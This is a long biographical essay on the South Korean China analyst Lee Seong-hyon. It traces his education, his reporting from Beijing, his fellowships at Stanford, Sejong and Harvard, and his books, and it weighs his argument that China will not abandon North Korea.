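# Lee Seong-hyon: the career and writings of a South Korean China analyst

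## Education and reporting from Beijing, to 2013

Lee Seong-hyon (이성현, 李成賢) is a South Korean analyst of China who lives in Boston. According to his Lowy Institute author page, *Seong-Hyon Lee*, he is an associate-in-research at Harvard University's Asia Center and also holds a senior fellowship at the George H. W. Bush Foundation for U.S.-China Relations. The Harvard position is a research affiliation, not a professorship. As a reporter in Beijing, he signed his articles Sunny Lee. Around 2013 he used Sunny Seong-hyon Lee, the form on the Jamestown Foundation's *Seong-hyon Lee* page, and he now publishes in English as Seong-Hyon Lee. Sung-Yoon Lee, a North Korea specialist who also has Harvard ties, is a different person.

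Lee took degrees in the United States, which South Korea relies on for its defence, and in China, which accounts for a large share of South Korea's trade. He then spent years in Beijing asking Chinese scholars and officials what they thought of the Koreas. The record of his training consists mostly of biographical notes that he or his hosts supplied, and they disagree in places.

### Degrees and the move to China

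Lee grew up in South Korea and took his first degree at Grinnell College, a liberal arts college in Iowa. He then earned a master's degree at Harvard, studied at Beijing Foreign Studies University, and completed a doctorate at Tsinghua University, also in Beijing. Shorenstein APARC, Stanford University's Asia-Pacific research centre, gives this order in its notice announcing him as a fellow for 2013–14, *Incoming Pantech Fellow Dr. Sunny Seong-hyon Lee to research on China-Korea relations*. The notice's wording suggests that the Beijing Foreign Studies degree was also a master's. Lee's later profile, *Welcome to the Sejong Institute* (2018), does not mention that university.

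His subject at Harvard is uncertain. Victoria Ruan, in *Outsider in search of the real China*, a 2013 interview for the South China Morning Post, called him a Harvard psychology graduate. Neither the Stanford notice nor his own profile names a subject, so the interview is the only source for psychology. The sources also differ slightly on the field of his doctorate. Ruan gave it as communications, while Lee's profile lists "political communication and global communication" in English and only political communication in Korean. These could easily be labels for one degree.

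Lee wrote his dissertation on how news media frame North Korea, focusing on the relationship between journalists and their sources. In media research, framing means choosing which parts of a story to emphasise and which to leave out. For North Korea, that choice depends heavily on whom a reporter can reach, since few can work inside the country and most rely on people elsewhere who claim to know it. Lee was still a doctoral candidate when the Korea Economic Institute, a Washington organisation that works on US-Korean relations, hosted him for a talk in January 2012 (KEI 2012). By the end of November that year, the Asan Institute, a policy institute in Seoul, listed his PhD as complete. *Seong-Hyon Lee, PhD*, a current University of South Florida profile meant to recommend him, adds that he was the only international student in his doctoral cohort and credits him with a "rare 'insider' perspective"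 on East Asian elite politics.

Lee told Ruan that Harvard had indirectly led him to China. The university held seminars on China almost every day, some with screenings of "underground" films that Beijing had banned, on subjects such as AIDS, drugs and homosexuality. Many Chinese felt that the films made their country look ugly, but Lee found them beautiful and concluded from them that not everyone in China "had been brainwashed". In 2001, he said, he decided he had to go.

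Salzburg Global, an Austrian-based organisation at whose programmes he taught, says he lived in China from 2002. For the move itself, 2002 seems the more likely year. According to his newspaper byline in December 2007, Lee had spent five years in Beijing, and Stanford said in 2013 that he had spent 11 years in China. Both dates could also be right if he decided to move in 2001 and arrived in 2002.

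### Reporting for The Korea Times

By August 2006 Lee was writing for OhmyNews, a South Korean site built on contributions from amateurs. Global Voices (2006), which collects citizen journalism from around the world, pointed its readers to an interview by "citizen reporter Sunny Lee" with the Chinese Korea expert Li Dunqiu, who said that Korea's future lay with China, not the United States. In late 2007 The Korea Times, an English-language daily in Seoul, was publishing Lee as a contributing writer, and by September 2008 he was its Beijing correspondent. He later became its chief China correspondent and then the first director of its China Research Center, a post he held by November 2012. His bylines show that he became chief China correspondent only after five or six of his 11 years in China, although the Jamestown Foundation's note can be read as saying that these last two jobs filled all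 11.

In an early opinion column, *Korea vs China*, Lee (2008) described Beijing's response to a warehouse fire in Icheon, southeast of Seoul, that killed 40 workers, 13 of them Chinese, on 7 January 2008. China's ambassador called at the South Korean foreign ministry the following morning, the consul general went to the site to help identify the dead, and President Hu Jintao appeared on television telling his government to work with Seoul. A representative of the warehouse said that the Chinese victims' compensation was well above what foreign labourers usually received. Lee compared this response with two hostage cases in Iraq, where militants beheaded the South Korean Kim Sun-il in 2004 and from which eight Chinese captives came home in 2005. He acknowledged the objection that televised welcomes for rescued citizens are propaganda, but asked, "isn't the role of a government to impress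 its people?"

The column is lively, but its comparison is weak. South Korea had troops in Iraq that Kim's captors wanted withdrawn, whereas China had none there. Much of the evidence for Beijing's diligence also came from Beijing itself, such as the foreign minister's assurance that officials were "working day and night".

His interviews from the same period are more careful, partly because he let the other person make the argument and then checked it. For *Anti-Korean Sentiment in China Evolutionary* (Lee, 2008), he spent three hours with Huang You-fu, an ethnic Korean historian in Beijing who advised the Chinese government on disputes over history with Seoul. Some Chinese spectators had cheered against South Korean teams at that summer's Olympics, and Huang blamed years of contemptuous South Korean reporting about China. He said another quarrel began after South Korea registered with UNESCO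 a custom that one region practises on the day of the Dano festival. A Chinese scholar whom the Koreans had consulted told reporters, and the story spread across China that Koreans were claiming the festival itself. When Lee said the Chinese government could contain unwanted content online, Huang replied that there were too many sites to watch and that the West would call it censorship.

Lee went back to Huang in January 2011. Over the previous year, Seoul had held North Korea responsible for sinking its warship Cheonan, the North had shelled the South's Yeonpyeong Island, and China had declined to condemn the North for either. Lee (2011), in *Did media generate misunderstanding between Seoul, Beijing?*, reported Huang's complaint that South Korean newspapers had twisted a remark by Xi Jinping, then China's leader-in-waiting. Xi had called the Korean War "great and just". Huang said Xi meant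 only China's entry into the war, for which the Chinese have a separate name. Lee found the two names used interchangeably on Baidu, China's most popular web portal. Against Huang's complaint, he also cited a false report in the Chinese press. In 2008 a newspaper in Guangdong reported that a Seoul professor had claimed Sun Yat-sen, the founder of modern China, as an ethnic Korean. Neither the professor nor the South Korean article that the newspaper cited as its source existed.

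Two months later, Lee interviewed Nicole Finnemann, research director at the Korea Economic Institute, for *North Korea manipulates China very effectively* (Lee, 2011). Finnemann argued that Pyongyang plays on China's fear of instability at its border, that China gives the North only a fraction of what it asks for, and that Seoul and Washington should stop "outsourcing" the problem to Beijing. Lee added that many South Koreans saw only a China standing by its Cold War ally, and suggested that they look past a story of good guys and bad guys. His later work returns to several of Finnemann's ideas.

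Lee was also in Beijing for part of the Six-Party Talks, the negotiations on North Korea's nuclear programme held from 2003 to 2009 among the two Koreas, China, the United States, Japan and Russia. China chaired the talks, and the basic offer was aid in exchange for disarmament. According to the University of South Florida, Lee covered the talks and observed the North Korean negotiators at close range, including Choe Son-hui, now the country's foreign minister. If he began reporting around 2006, he would have seen only the later rounds.

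Alongside his newspaper job, Lee wrote for Asia Times, an online paper in Hong Kong, including a piece titled "Why North Korea may muddle along". As an internal reviewer for the International Crisis Group, a conflict-research organisation, he read drafts of its reports on North Korea and that country's ties with China. From late 2012 he also wrote regular columns in Chinese for the Financial Times' Chinese edition, the website of the Hong Kong paper Ta Kung Pao, and Phoenix. The columns' subjects included the neglect of North Korea in the US election and cultural explanations for the crash of an Asiana airliner in July 2013.

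### The Global Times

Lee's best-known public remark in these years was an attack on the Global Times, a nationalist tabloid that belongs to the Communist Party's People's Daily group. At a seminar in 2012, he said the paper ought to "exit the stage of history" because it did more to hinder China's image abroad than to improve it. Ruan, who interviewed Lee, wrote that the remark made headlines and described him as challenging China's incongruities, "sometimes with controversial results".

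Lee had already written about the Global Times in the January 2011 article. He pointed out that the paper had accused South Korean media in May 2010 of creating anti-China feeling, and had then run an editorial that December saying that China should "teach South Korea a good lesson". South Korean outlets responded by calling China arrogant. In 2012 he criticized the paper on similar practical grounds, saying it was bad at making China look good.

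The quarrel in 2012 does not seem to have kept Lee out of party publications. A Salzburg Global profile from before he finished his doctorate lists the Global Times among the outlets that had published him, and the paper did so again in July 2016. In the year of the seminar, Xinwen Zhanxian, a journal from the same People's Daily group, printed his article on what the song "Gangnam Style" could teach about soft power. It probably helped that he had framed his criticism of the newspaper's methods as advice on how China could do better.

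### Media research and official statements

The soft-power article was one of at least half a dozen papers on journalism and public opinion that Lee published in Chinese between 2011 and 2013. One dealt with advocacy journalism in South Korea and another with legal and institutional protection for journalists there. In a third, on social media in the Arab Spring, he used sociologists' distinction between strong ties, such as close friendship, and weak ties, such as acquaintance, to ask how weak ties could have such strong political effects. He also compared the "public opinion fields" of China and South Korea. Chinese writers often use that term to distinguish what official media carry from what people say among themselves.

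For Zhongguo Jizhe, a journal of the state news agency Xinhua, he interviewed foreign correspondents in China about their working conditions. He had reported on the same subject five years earlier in *Foreign Journalists in China Call for More Press Freedom* (Lee, 2007). There he cited a survey by the correspondents' club in which 40 percent of 163 respondents had experienced some form of interference that year, from surveillance to violence. He gave equal space to people who thought conditions were improving, including CNN's Beijing bureau chief.

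*Chinese Perspective on North Korea and Korean Unification* (Lee, 2013) contains the clearest statement of what he drew from all this. The Korea Economic Institute published it after an earlier version, *Chinese Perspectives on North Korea and Korean Unification* (Lee, 2012). Lee wrote that foreigners tended to dismiss Chinese scholars on the grounds that they repeat the party line, sometimes reading a prepared speech word for word to an international audience, and have no part in making policy.

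Lee thought that the first complaint overlooked how useful it was to hear the official position repeated faithfully, since most Chinese officials will not give interviews. He was frustrated by how little the scholars would add to it, which he put down mainly to a lack of trust. He thought foreigners were simply wrong on the second complaint. Chinese academics rarely move into government jobs and back, as Americans do, but he attributed this to rigid rules on pay and seniority, not secrecy. As a graduate student he had watched ministries commission policy projects from universities, and many officials were former students or classmates of the professors they consulted.

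In November and December 2011, as part of his doctoral work, Lee gave a written questionnaire in Chinese to 46 experts on Korea at universities and state-run think tanks. He had interviewed some of them for years as a reporter and found others through their institutions' websites. Several of those he approached declined because the subject was too sensitive. Those who agreed took an average of 21 minutes to complete the questionnaire, compared with six or seven minutes in trials.

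Some answers departed from Beijing's public position. The government kept urging a return to the Six-Party Talks, but a quarter of the respondents considered the talks dead in practice, and 53 percent would rely on them only because there was no alternative. About one in four called China's effort to contain North Korea's nuclear programme a failure, which Lee thought an official document was unlikely to admit. When asked who had the most influence over North Korea, more respondents chose the United States than China. Lee used that result to show how much the international media's account differed from Chinese experts' own.

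A quarter of 46 is about a dozen people, and Lee's acquaintances were among them. He valued scholars because they reflect what the government thinks, but he found their answers revealing where they departed from the government's line. These views can both be true if officials privately doubt their public position. But a questionnaire cannot distinguish a scholar who is passing on a ministry's doubts from one who is expressing only his own, and Lee offered no test that would.

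Lee saw how much damage the confusion could do in a newspaper. In *China-NK relations and information asymmetry*, Lee (2016) described a meeting with Deng Yuwen, whom he considered one of the people who had shaped how the world saw China's relations with North Korea. Deng had been deputy editor of the Study Times, a newspaper of the Central Party School, which trains officials the party is about to promote. On 27 February 2013, the Financial Times printed an article by Deng urging China to abandon North Korea. On the same day, its Chinese edition carried a column by Lee on the consequences of China's "indulgence" of the North.

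## Research posts from Stanford and Sejong to Harvard, since 2013

In 2013 Lee moved from newspaper work into research. Most of his posts since then have been fellowships and visiting positions, which seldom come with staff. The exception was the Sejong Institute near Seoul, where he ran two units. Few of his profiles give both a start and an end date for a post, so some of the dates below come from comparing profiles from different times.

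### Stanford, 2013–14

Lee spent the academic year 2013–14 at Stanford as the Pantech Fellow in Korean Studies. The fellowship, which the South Korean phone maker Pantech had paid for since 2004, was for people in mid-career, which suited a reporter with a new doctorate. According to Shorenstein APARC's *Sunny Seong-Hyon Lee*, he was to give lectures, join research meetings, and work on a book he planned to write about relations between China and Korea, especially since the death of the North Korean leader Kim Jong-il in December 2011. None of the books he now lists fits that description, though some of his later journal articles cover similar topics.

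He kept writing for newspapers throughout the fellowship. When Kim Jong-un had his uncle Jang Song-thaek executed in December 2013, Lee published articles on the affair in the Financial Times' Chinese edition, the Seoul weekly JoongAng Sunday and Phoenix, all between 13 and 20 December.

At the same time he was a non-resident James A. Kelly Fellow at Pacific Forum CSIS, a policy institute in Honolulu. Lee wrote for the institute's PacNet newsletter in 2013, on whether China's soft power would work on South Korea, and again in 2017. He also worked with the China specialist Linda Jakobson on the Arctic interests of the north-east Asian states, a subject far from his usual one. Their study came out in 2013, and a book chapter followed in 2016.

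His profiles list no post between Stanford and early 2016. He published steadily in those months, on South Korea's view of Russia's seizure of Crimea, on how poorly Seoul read China's intentions, and on repairing relations between Seoul and Tokyo.

### The Sejong Institute, from about 2016 to 2020 or 2021

The Sejong Institute is a private policy research institute that studies security, unification and foreign affairs. Lee had joined it by 25 February 2016, the date of the earliest Sejong commentary listed in *Welcome to the Sejong Institute*. He may have arrived some weeks earlier.

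That first commentary, typical of what he wrote there, dealt with a remark by China's ambassador about THAAD, a US missile-defence system that Washington and Seoul were then discussing for South Korea. Lee considered what "undiplomatic" language means in Chinese diplomacy and how Seoul should respond. South Korea decided in July 2016 to accept the system, and China retaliated economically. Lee came to write about THAAD more often than any subject except North Korea.

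Lee contributed to at least three of the institute's series of short papers: the numbered commentaries, the policy briefings, and a monthly called Jeongse-wa Jeongchaek ("Situation and Policy"). These papers interpret events for officials, legislators and journalists who are still deciding how to respond. One of Lee's briefings gave a South Korean assessment of Donald Trump's first summit with Xi Jinping in 2017. Another examined Chinese "public opinion warfare" over THAAD, which let him use his training in media research. He also wrote at least five of the 22 commentaries numbered 334 to 355, which date mostly from 2017.

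By June 2018 Lee was director of both the Center for Chinese Studies and the Department of Unification Strategy. In South Korea, "unification" covers policy towards North Korea in general, so the two jobs matched his two areas of expertise. He may have started them only that year. ChinaFile, an online magazine about China that ran his comments between February 2016 and January 2018, describes him only as a research fellow in a contributor note that already cites a 2018 article of his. This is weak evidence, though, because such notes often leave out titles.

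He gave up the directorship of the unification department first. The Institute for Corean-American Studies, a US organisation, made him a fellow on 28 February 2020, and its announcement (ICAS, 2020) listed his China directorship as current and his unification directorship as past. The institute's profile of him, last modified on 15 May 2020, has the same wording. Harvard's Fairbank Center, where he was a visiting scholar from 2021, lists the China directorship as a previous post, so he probably left Sejong between mid-2020 and some point in 2021.

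While at Sejong, Lee was also a non-resident senior research fellow at Peking University's Center for Korean Peninsula Studies. He held that position by 2018, but it does not appear in the 2020 announcement. The fellowship gave him a formal tie to Chinese academia while Beijing was punishing South Korea over THAAD.

Lee Seong-hyon is easily confused with Sung-Yoon Lee, a North Korea specialist, because both have held posts at the Sejong Institute. Sung-Yoon Lee became a principal fellow there in August 2025, several years after Lee Seong-hyon left, according to Chatham House's *Sung-Yoon Lee*.

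### Harvard and the Bush China Foundation

Lee was a visiting scholar at the Fairbank Center for Chinese Studies from 2021 to 2023, working on contemporary relations between China and South Korea. He then became a visiting scholar at Harvard's Asia Center, and held that title in June 2024, when the Korea Economic Institute published a piece he wrote on relations among South Korea, Japan and China. He is now an associate-in-research at the Asia Center.

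His fellowship at the George H. W. Bush Foundation for U.S.-China Relations overlapped with his years at Harvard's Fairbank Center. An undated profile from Dragoman Global, an advisory firm, lists the two positions together, so he had joined the foundation by 2023.

The foundation, usually called the Bush China Foundation, began in May 2017 with the former president's support and started full operations in September 2019. His son Neil Bush chairs it. In *Our Mission*, its president, David Firestein, places the foundation in the "sensible center" of the American debate on China. He regards China as the most formidable competitor that Americans now alive will face, but not as an enemy of the United States. He adds that staff members have criticised Beijing over Taiwan, Hong Kong, human rights, trade and its early response to COVID-19.

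In practice, this organisation is for people who want the two governments to keep talking. Its team page lists a former Republican senator, Harvard's William Kirby, academics from Tsinghua and Peking universities, and a researcher at the China Institute of International Studies in Beijing. Lee is also listed there, which associates him with supporters of engagement. But the listing is weak evidence of his own views, because fellows need not share their host's opinions and he called his latest book *The New Cold War*.

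The foundation's page about Lee is out of date. It still lists him as a visiting scholar at the Asia Center and announces a book for 2024. Unlike the fuller accounts of his training, it mentions that he has lived in Japan as well as in the United States and China, for a total of 22 years abroad.

The University of South Florida's 2026 profile of Lee, the newest full one, confirms his current positions at the Bush China Foundation and the Asia Center. It appears in the list of fellows of the university's Global and National Security Institute. Lee wrote a "decision brief" for the institute on nuclear deterrence among the United States, China and Russia, a short paper much like those he produced at Sejong. The profile also lists a newer interest in the ties among China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, a group American analysts call "CRINK".

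### Columns, television and briefings

While at Stanford, Lee wrote a column, its title roughly translated as "Sunny Lee's Peek at China", for JoongAng Sunday, the weekend paper of the JoongAng Ilbo, one of Seoul's largest dailies. Between September 2013 and July 2014 he wrote there about Chinese exceptionalism, the Communist Party's methods of taming intellectuals, and South Korean newspapers' failure to understand either Washington or Beijing. He later contributed to the daily too. In one article he asked why a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman would claim never to have heard of the widely known restrictions on South Korean entertainment.

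He wrote his longest run of columns for The Korea Times, his former employer. It published about three dozen of them from February 2016 to August 2017, usually one every two weeks. Most were about China and North Korea, THAAD, or how Trump's election would affect these issues. He occasionally wrote about Chinese journalism or how little Koreans and Chinese know about each other.

Lee's columns and Sejong papers drew on the same work. On 18 March 2016 he explained in The Korea Times why China had proposed a peace treaty for the Korean peninsula, and three days later he published a Sejong commentary on the same question. In the summer of 2017 he wrote in both outlets that North Korea had passed a "red line" and entered a "red zone". Officials in Seoul and English-speaking diplomats would have met the same argument within days of each other. A count of his publications therefore overstates the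 number of separate ideas in them.

Lee also wrote for Chinese readers. Four days after the THAAD decision, The Korea Times ran his column on how the dispute was affecting Koreans' image of China, and the same day the Global Times printed his warning that Beijing could not risk pushing Seoul closer to Washington. Few South Korean analysts could have made that case directly to a Chinese audience during the dispute. That autumn he wrote in Chinese for The Paper, a Shanghai news site, about whether the United States might use force against North Korea.

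Lee has given television lectures on JTBC, a South Korean network, and joined discussions on Arirang, an English-language broadcaster in Seoul. Foreign newspapers, especially the Straits Times of Singapore, have often quoted him on South Korean politics as well as on China.

His work with politicians and the military is harder to assess. According to his profile at the Bush China Foundation, he has briefed South Korean presidential candidates and senior lawmakers. The University of South Florida adds US congressional delegations, senior diplomats and the leadership of the Indo-Pacific Command, the US military headquarters for the region. Neither account names the candidates or gives dates. In 2020 ICAS wrote that he had twice given "lectures and talks" at the command. The newer, grander description is that he has briefed its leaders, and it is unclear whether this refers to the same visits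 or later ones. He has had access to policymakers, but there is no public evidence that any of them acted on what he told them.

### Books

Lee's first listed book came out in Korean in 2019, while he was at Sejong. The University of South Florida translates its title as *U.S.–China War: The Victor and the Future World Order*, while the Bush China Foundation uses *The U.S.-China Competition: Who Will Rule the World?* These look like loose translations of the same Korean title, though "war" and "competition" suggest rather different books to an English reader.

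*South Korean Diplomacy at a Turning Point in the International Order* followed in 2024 and *The New Cold War: U.S.-China Rivalry and the Future of Global Power* in 2025. The second was a "Sejong Book" selection, part of a South Korean government scheme that supplies recommended titles to libraries. The scheme is unrelated to the Sejong Institute.

Lee's Korean translation of *Zhou Enlai: A Life* appeared in January 2026. The original, by the historian Chen Jian, is an 800-page biography of China's premier from 1949 until his death in 1976. The Publishers Weekly review singled out the book's account of Zhou's relationship with Mao Zedong, who began as Zhou's subordinate and ended with total power over him.

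The Bush China Foundation and the Korea Economic Institute both reported that Lee was writing *100-Year Competition Between the U.S. and China: China's Rise and America's Response*, for publication in 2024. His 2026 profile lists four books, none with that title. His 2024 book is about South Korean diplomacy, so the project more likely became *The New Cold War*, which covers the announced subject and came out a year later. No publisher or profile confirms this, and he may have dropped the original plan.

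### Reading the fall of a general

Lee's recent short commentary in English appears mainly in The Interpreter, the online magazine of the Lowy Institute in Sydney. His author page there lists five articles. Three are about China's acceptance of a nuclear North Korea or its alignment with Pyongyang and Moscow, and one is about South Korea's agreement with Washington on nuclear submarines. The fifth, on General Zhang Youxia, is not about Korea and shows how Lee interprets Chinese politics.

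Zhang was vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces under Xi Jinping. According to King's College London's *Why Xi purged China's top military general* (2026), he lost his position on 23 January 2026, after most of the commission's other members had lost theirs within three years. The authorities announced only that he was under investigation for serious violations of discipline and law.

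In *Zhang Youxia* (2026), Lee first considered what sentence Zhang could receive. Chinese law bars the death penalty for defendants aged 75 or over at trial, except for killings by especially cruel means, and Zhang was born in 1950. Lee therefore thought the terms of a prison sentence would matter most. He pointed to an amendment that lets courts in corruption cases convert a suspended death sentence to life imprisonment without commutation or parole, which would permanently remove Zhang from politics without executing him.

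The legal part of Lee's article is less solid than it looks. The route he describes starts from a suspended death sentence, which Chinese law treats as a form of the death penalty, so the age limit would seem to rule it out for Zhang. Lee does not address this problem, though he did present the amendment as a precedent and not a prediction. A court could still give Zhang an ordinary life sentence.

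Lee's political analysis is better. He noted that authoritative Chinese media accused General Zhang of having "trampled on" the "chairman responsibility system", the rule that final military command belongs to the party's top leader. In earlier purges, he wrote, official accounts had stressed Zhou Yongkang's faction and Bo Xilai's personal misconduct, whereas the charge against Zhang concerned the chain of command. Lee concluded that Zhang's offence was becoming too influential for a system in which everyone must be replaceable. He added that a leader who values loyalty over professional advice runs a greater risk of groupthink, most dangerously over Taiwan.

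Many others reached a similar view. The Swedish Institute of International Affairs' *The meaning of Zhang Youxia's downfall* (2026) counted 29 expert explanations that cited a power struggle, ten that cited corruption and seven that cited a policy disagreement.

Lee was cautious about the most sensational claim, a Wall Street Journal report that Zhang had been accused in internal briefings of leaking nuclear information to the United States. He noted that the accusation would help the leadership whether or not it was true, since officers would not sympathise with a traitor. The charge about command also came from the people who removed Zhang, and it could help them in the same way. Lee treated it as a clue to the real reason for the purge, though he had no independent evidence for it.

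## His argument that China will not abandon North Korea

China signed a defence treaty with North Korea in 1961 and has no other formal ally. Since 2013 Lee has argued that Beijing will keep this ally even when its nuclear tests anger China, because Beijing values the North as a buffer against the United States. He was answering a popular view that China was near a "tipping point", beyond which North Korea would be more of a burden than a benefit.

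### The case for a tipping point

North Korea launched a long-range rocket in December 2012 and carried out its third nuclear test two months later, despite repeated warnings from Chinese diplomats. The test site was about 100 kilometres from China. Schools near the border evacuated their pupils, and Chinese citizens protested outside the North Korean embassy.

Lee (2016), in *Why Did We Get China Wrong?*, named some of the people who saw a turning point in China's policy toward North Korea. President Barack Obama said in March 2013 that China was "recalculating" that policy. Richard Haass, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, wrote in 2014 that China now saw North Korea as more of a liability than an asset. The South Korean scholar Lee Chung Min thought Xi Jinping would have to decide whether North Korea was an asset or a liability. In 2015 South Korea's president, Park Geun-hye,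 said she and Xi had agreed to cooperate on peaceful reunification, which many South Korean media took to mean that China had chosen South Korea over North Korea.

They had some good evidence. After the rocket launch, China accepted a full UN Security Council resolution, whereas launches in April 2009 and April 2012 had each led only to a statement by the council's president, as Pacific Forum (2013) pointed out. China voted for further sanctions after the nuclear test, and its UN ambassador said he wanted them "completely enforced". The state-owned Bank of China reportedly stopped dealing with North Korea's main foreign exchange bank. The Asan Forum's *China Cleaves Northeast Asia in Two, 2013-2016* also describes Kim Jong Un as aloof from China when Xi took power.

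### Deng, Xi and the sanctions

Lee first set out his case in *Firm Warning, Light Consequences*, which the Jamestown Foundation published in November 2013. He asked whether China had changed its policy or only its tone. His sources were official Chinese media, trade figures, interviews with Chinese experts, and a visit in May to Dandong, a Chinese city on the North Korean border. He concluded that Beijing still wanted "no war, no instability, no nukes", in that order. He examined the same question at greater length in the 2016 paper, with more interviews.

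He started with Deng Yuwen, the party editor whose Financial Times article had urged China to abandon North Korea. Many foreigners assumed someone senior had approved it. Deng told Lee in March 2013 that the article was his own idea and that several Chinese outlets had rejected it first. The foreign ministry complained to Deng's employer, which dismissed him. Deng did not expect China to follow his advice. In Lee's newspaper account of their meeting, Deng explained that the leadership believed an angry public was "not thinking clearly from the national interest's perspective".

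The interview is Lee's best evidence because it removes one of the main reasons for thinking that policy had changed, though it can't show what the leaders were saying to each other.

Xi's speech at the Boao Forum in April 2013 is harder to interpret. He said that no one should throw the world into chaos for selfish gain, and newspapers abroad reported a rebuke to North Korea. Lee, who was in the audience, noted that the People's Daily soon blamed Western countries for turmoil in Libya, Egypt and Tunisia, while the China Daily mentioned Syria and the South China Sea. He concluded that Xi had meant the United States. But the Chinese articles came out after the foreign headlines, so they show how Beijing wanted people to read the remark, not necessarily whom Xi had in mind. Xi may have been happy for both countries to feel criticised.

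Lee compared what China said about sanctions with what it did. Business people in Dandong told him that trade was largely intact, and many local bank employees had not heard of the sanctions. One resident said that packing a truck took about three hours, so customs officers could not unload every one. China's trade with North Korea rose 10.4 percent in 2013 to a record $6.5 billion. This growth supports Lee's point that Beijing had worked to keep the sanctions narrow, but it doesn't show that China broke them, since most of the trade was legal.

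Lee went too far when he called China's UN votes "usual". Beijing had backed sanctions after all three nuclear tests, but he also wrote that it preferred lesser measures for missile tests, and the resolution on the December 2012 rocket departed from that. He was also quick to accept an official denial about oil. Chinese data showed no crude exports to North Korea in February 2013, but the Chinese ambassador said he had never heard of a stoppage, and Lee called this the most authoritative answer. South Korean intelligence officials gave him better support, since they saw no sign of the industrial shutdown that a real cut-off would cause.

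The disagreement also depends largely on what counts as a policy shift. Lee defined it as willingness to "abandon" North Korea, because that was Deng's proposal and the best-known version of the idea. This is a very demanding definition, since Haass could be right that Beijing had come to see North Korea as a liability even if Beijing never abandoned it. Lee allowed for a "tactical change", which covers much of what the other side had noticed.

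Others reached similar conclusions at the time. 38 North's *China's North Korea Policy* (2013) warned in July against mistaking bolder rhetoric for a lasting shift, and the International Crisis Group (2013) reported in December that China tolerated the North's nuclear ambitions. Stephanie Kleine-Ahlbrandt of the US Institute of Peace told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2014 that China had not reordered its priorities. Lee had corresponded with her for his first paper and cited her testimony in his second, so their conclusions were not fully independent. His main additions were the interview with Deng and the reporting from the border.

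### Why anger did not change the policy

Lee argues that Beijing's view of North Korea depends mostly on the state of China's rivalry with Washington. As that rivalry deepens, the United States strengthens its alliances with Japan and South Korea, and China has more use for a state that keeps American troops away from its border. A North Korean collapse would therefore be worse for China than a nuclear-armed North Korea. One strategist at a government think tank told Lee that India, Pakistan and Russia already had nuclear weapons, and that one more nuclear neighbour was no problem "per se" if relations stayed friendly.

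Chinese analysts also told him that Washington was trying to "kill with a borrowed sword" by making China topple the North. They saw a warning in Russia, which courted Seoul after the Soviet collapse and lost its influence in Pyongyang. On this view, China punishes North Korea just enough to stay credible with Washington. Lee described this with a Chinese saying about changing the soup but not the medicine, which means changing the form of something but not its substance.

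Lee's explanation allows for change, which he acknowledged more openly two years later. Kim and Lee (2018), in *Historical Perspective on China's "Tipping Point" with North Korea*, asked whether the North was still a buffer and what might persuade China to give it up. They drew on Chinese and Russian archives, including records of Mao Zedong's conversations in their personal collection. Kim Donggil is a historian who directed the Peking University centre where Lee was a non-resident fellow.

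In October 1950, with US forces advancing through North Korea, Mao twice told Stalin that China would not send troops. According to Kim and Lee, Mao changed his mind because he expected the Americans to halt at a line between Pyongyang and Wonsan, which would let China hold the north without fighting them. In 1956 Beijing and Moscow sent a delegation to Pyongyang to make Kim Il-sung reinstate rivals he had purged. Two years later Chinese troops left at Kim Il-sung's request. China became generous only when it needed his support in its quarrel with the Soviet Union, and even then, in 1975, Mao refused to approve an attack on the South.

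Kim and Lee concluded that China's policy was "not fixed but fluid" and that China regarded North Korea as "inherently expendable" if a good alternative appeared. The first conclusion is sounder than the second. Mao hesitated, but he sent an army when American forces were approaching his border. It seems more likely that he valued the buffer and hoped to secure it with little sacrifice.

Kim and Lee argued that a fundamental improvement in US-China relations would remove the North's value, while a formal alliance of the United States, Japan and South Korea would make a Chinese shift "basically impossible". They also suggested terms on which Beijing might accept Korean unification. American troops could stay south of the 38th parallel, or a unified Korea could keep only a police-type force in the north while China pulled its army back from the border. But they thought a Chinese shift very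 unlikely in the near future. Lee did think there was a tipping point, but he disagreed with Haass and Obama about how close it was and what would cause it.

### The record since 2017

The 2017 sanctions were a harder test of Lee's argument than those of 2013. North Korea tested long-range missiles and carried out its sixth nuclear test that year, and China voted for UN measures that covered ordinary exports such as coal, seafood and textiles. By Lee's own figures, trade between the two countries has fallen since his first paper, from $6.5 billion in 2013 to about $2.73 billion in 2025. The North's border closure during the pandemic also hurt trade, so these figures are only a rough guide to the sanctions' effect. Still, Lee's 2016 phrase "moderately punishing" is too mild for the sanctions Beijing agreed to in 2017.

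Lee's main prediction, that China would not abandon North Korea, held up through the worst period in the relationship in years. Xi and Kim met for the first time in March 2018 and had met five times by the end of June 2019, when Xi visited Pyongyang.

Shin Sang-jin's (신상진) 2017 study of China's North Korea policy in Xi's first term, *시진핑 집권 1기 중국의 대북정책 조정*, also gives Lee's mechanism some independent support. Shin found that Beijing moved closer to Pyongyang when conflict with Washington deepened. When US-China relations were good, Beijing cooperated with Washington on the nuclear issue and its ties with the North suffered. This account therefore explains the periods of poor relations with the North, which Lee's papers of 2013 and 2016 tended to play down.

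The thaw of 2018 is less useful for testing Lee's argument, because US-China relations were worsening just as Kim was preparing to meet Donald Trump and Xi had reason to fear being left out. US-China rivalry was certainly drawing China and North Korea together by 2020, but Shin Jong-ho (신종호, 2020), of South Korea's state unification institute, attributed their closeness to a combination of that rivalry, the North's economic hardship, stalled talks with Washington and frozen relations with Seoul. Kong's *How China Views North Korea's Readiness to Reform* looked instead at whether Beijing believes the North will reform its economy. Lee's University of South Florida profile lists a 2020 journal article by him, "China-North Korea Relations under U.S.-China Geopolitical Rivalry".

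### From keeping an ally to embracing its weapons

In September 2025 Kim stood beside Xi and Vladimir Putin at a military parade in Beijing. Lee argued in *The China-Russia-North Korea alliance that needs no name* that China was getting the benefits of an alliance while avoiding its obligations. A month later, he pointed out in *The great omission* that China's account of the Xi-Kim meeting had left out "denuclearisation", which had been a standard term for years. He called this a clarification of existing policy and "not a Chinese policy revolution".

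Lee made this case most fully that November in *PRC–Russia–DPRK Relations Grow Closer* (2025). He counted four Chinese texts in three months that omitted the word, including the account of Xi's meeting with South Korea's president, and considered the omission a deliberate *tifa*, or fixed official wording. He also described a new border tourism road, a high-speed railway to the Changbai mountains, and Russian-Chinese payments in renminbi that could give cover to North Korean trade. He expected the arrangement to last because officials repeat standard wording, reviving the old phrase would annoy both partners for no gain, and the trade networks had been expensive to build. He wrote that the three countries had no formal alliance but that their relationship worked like an "axis".

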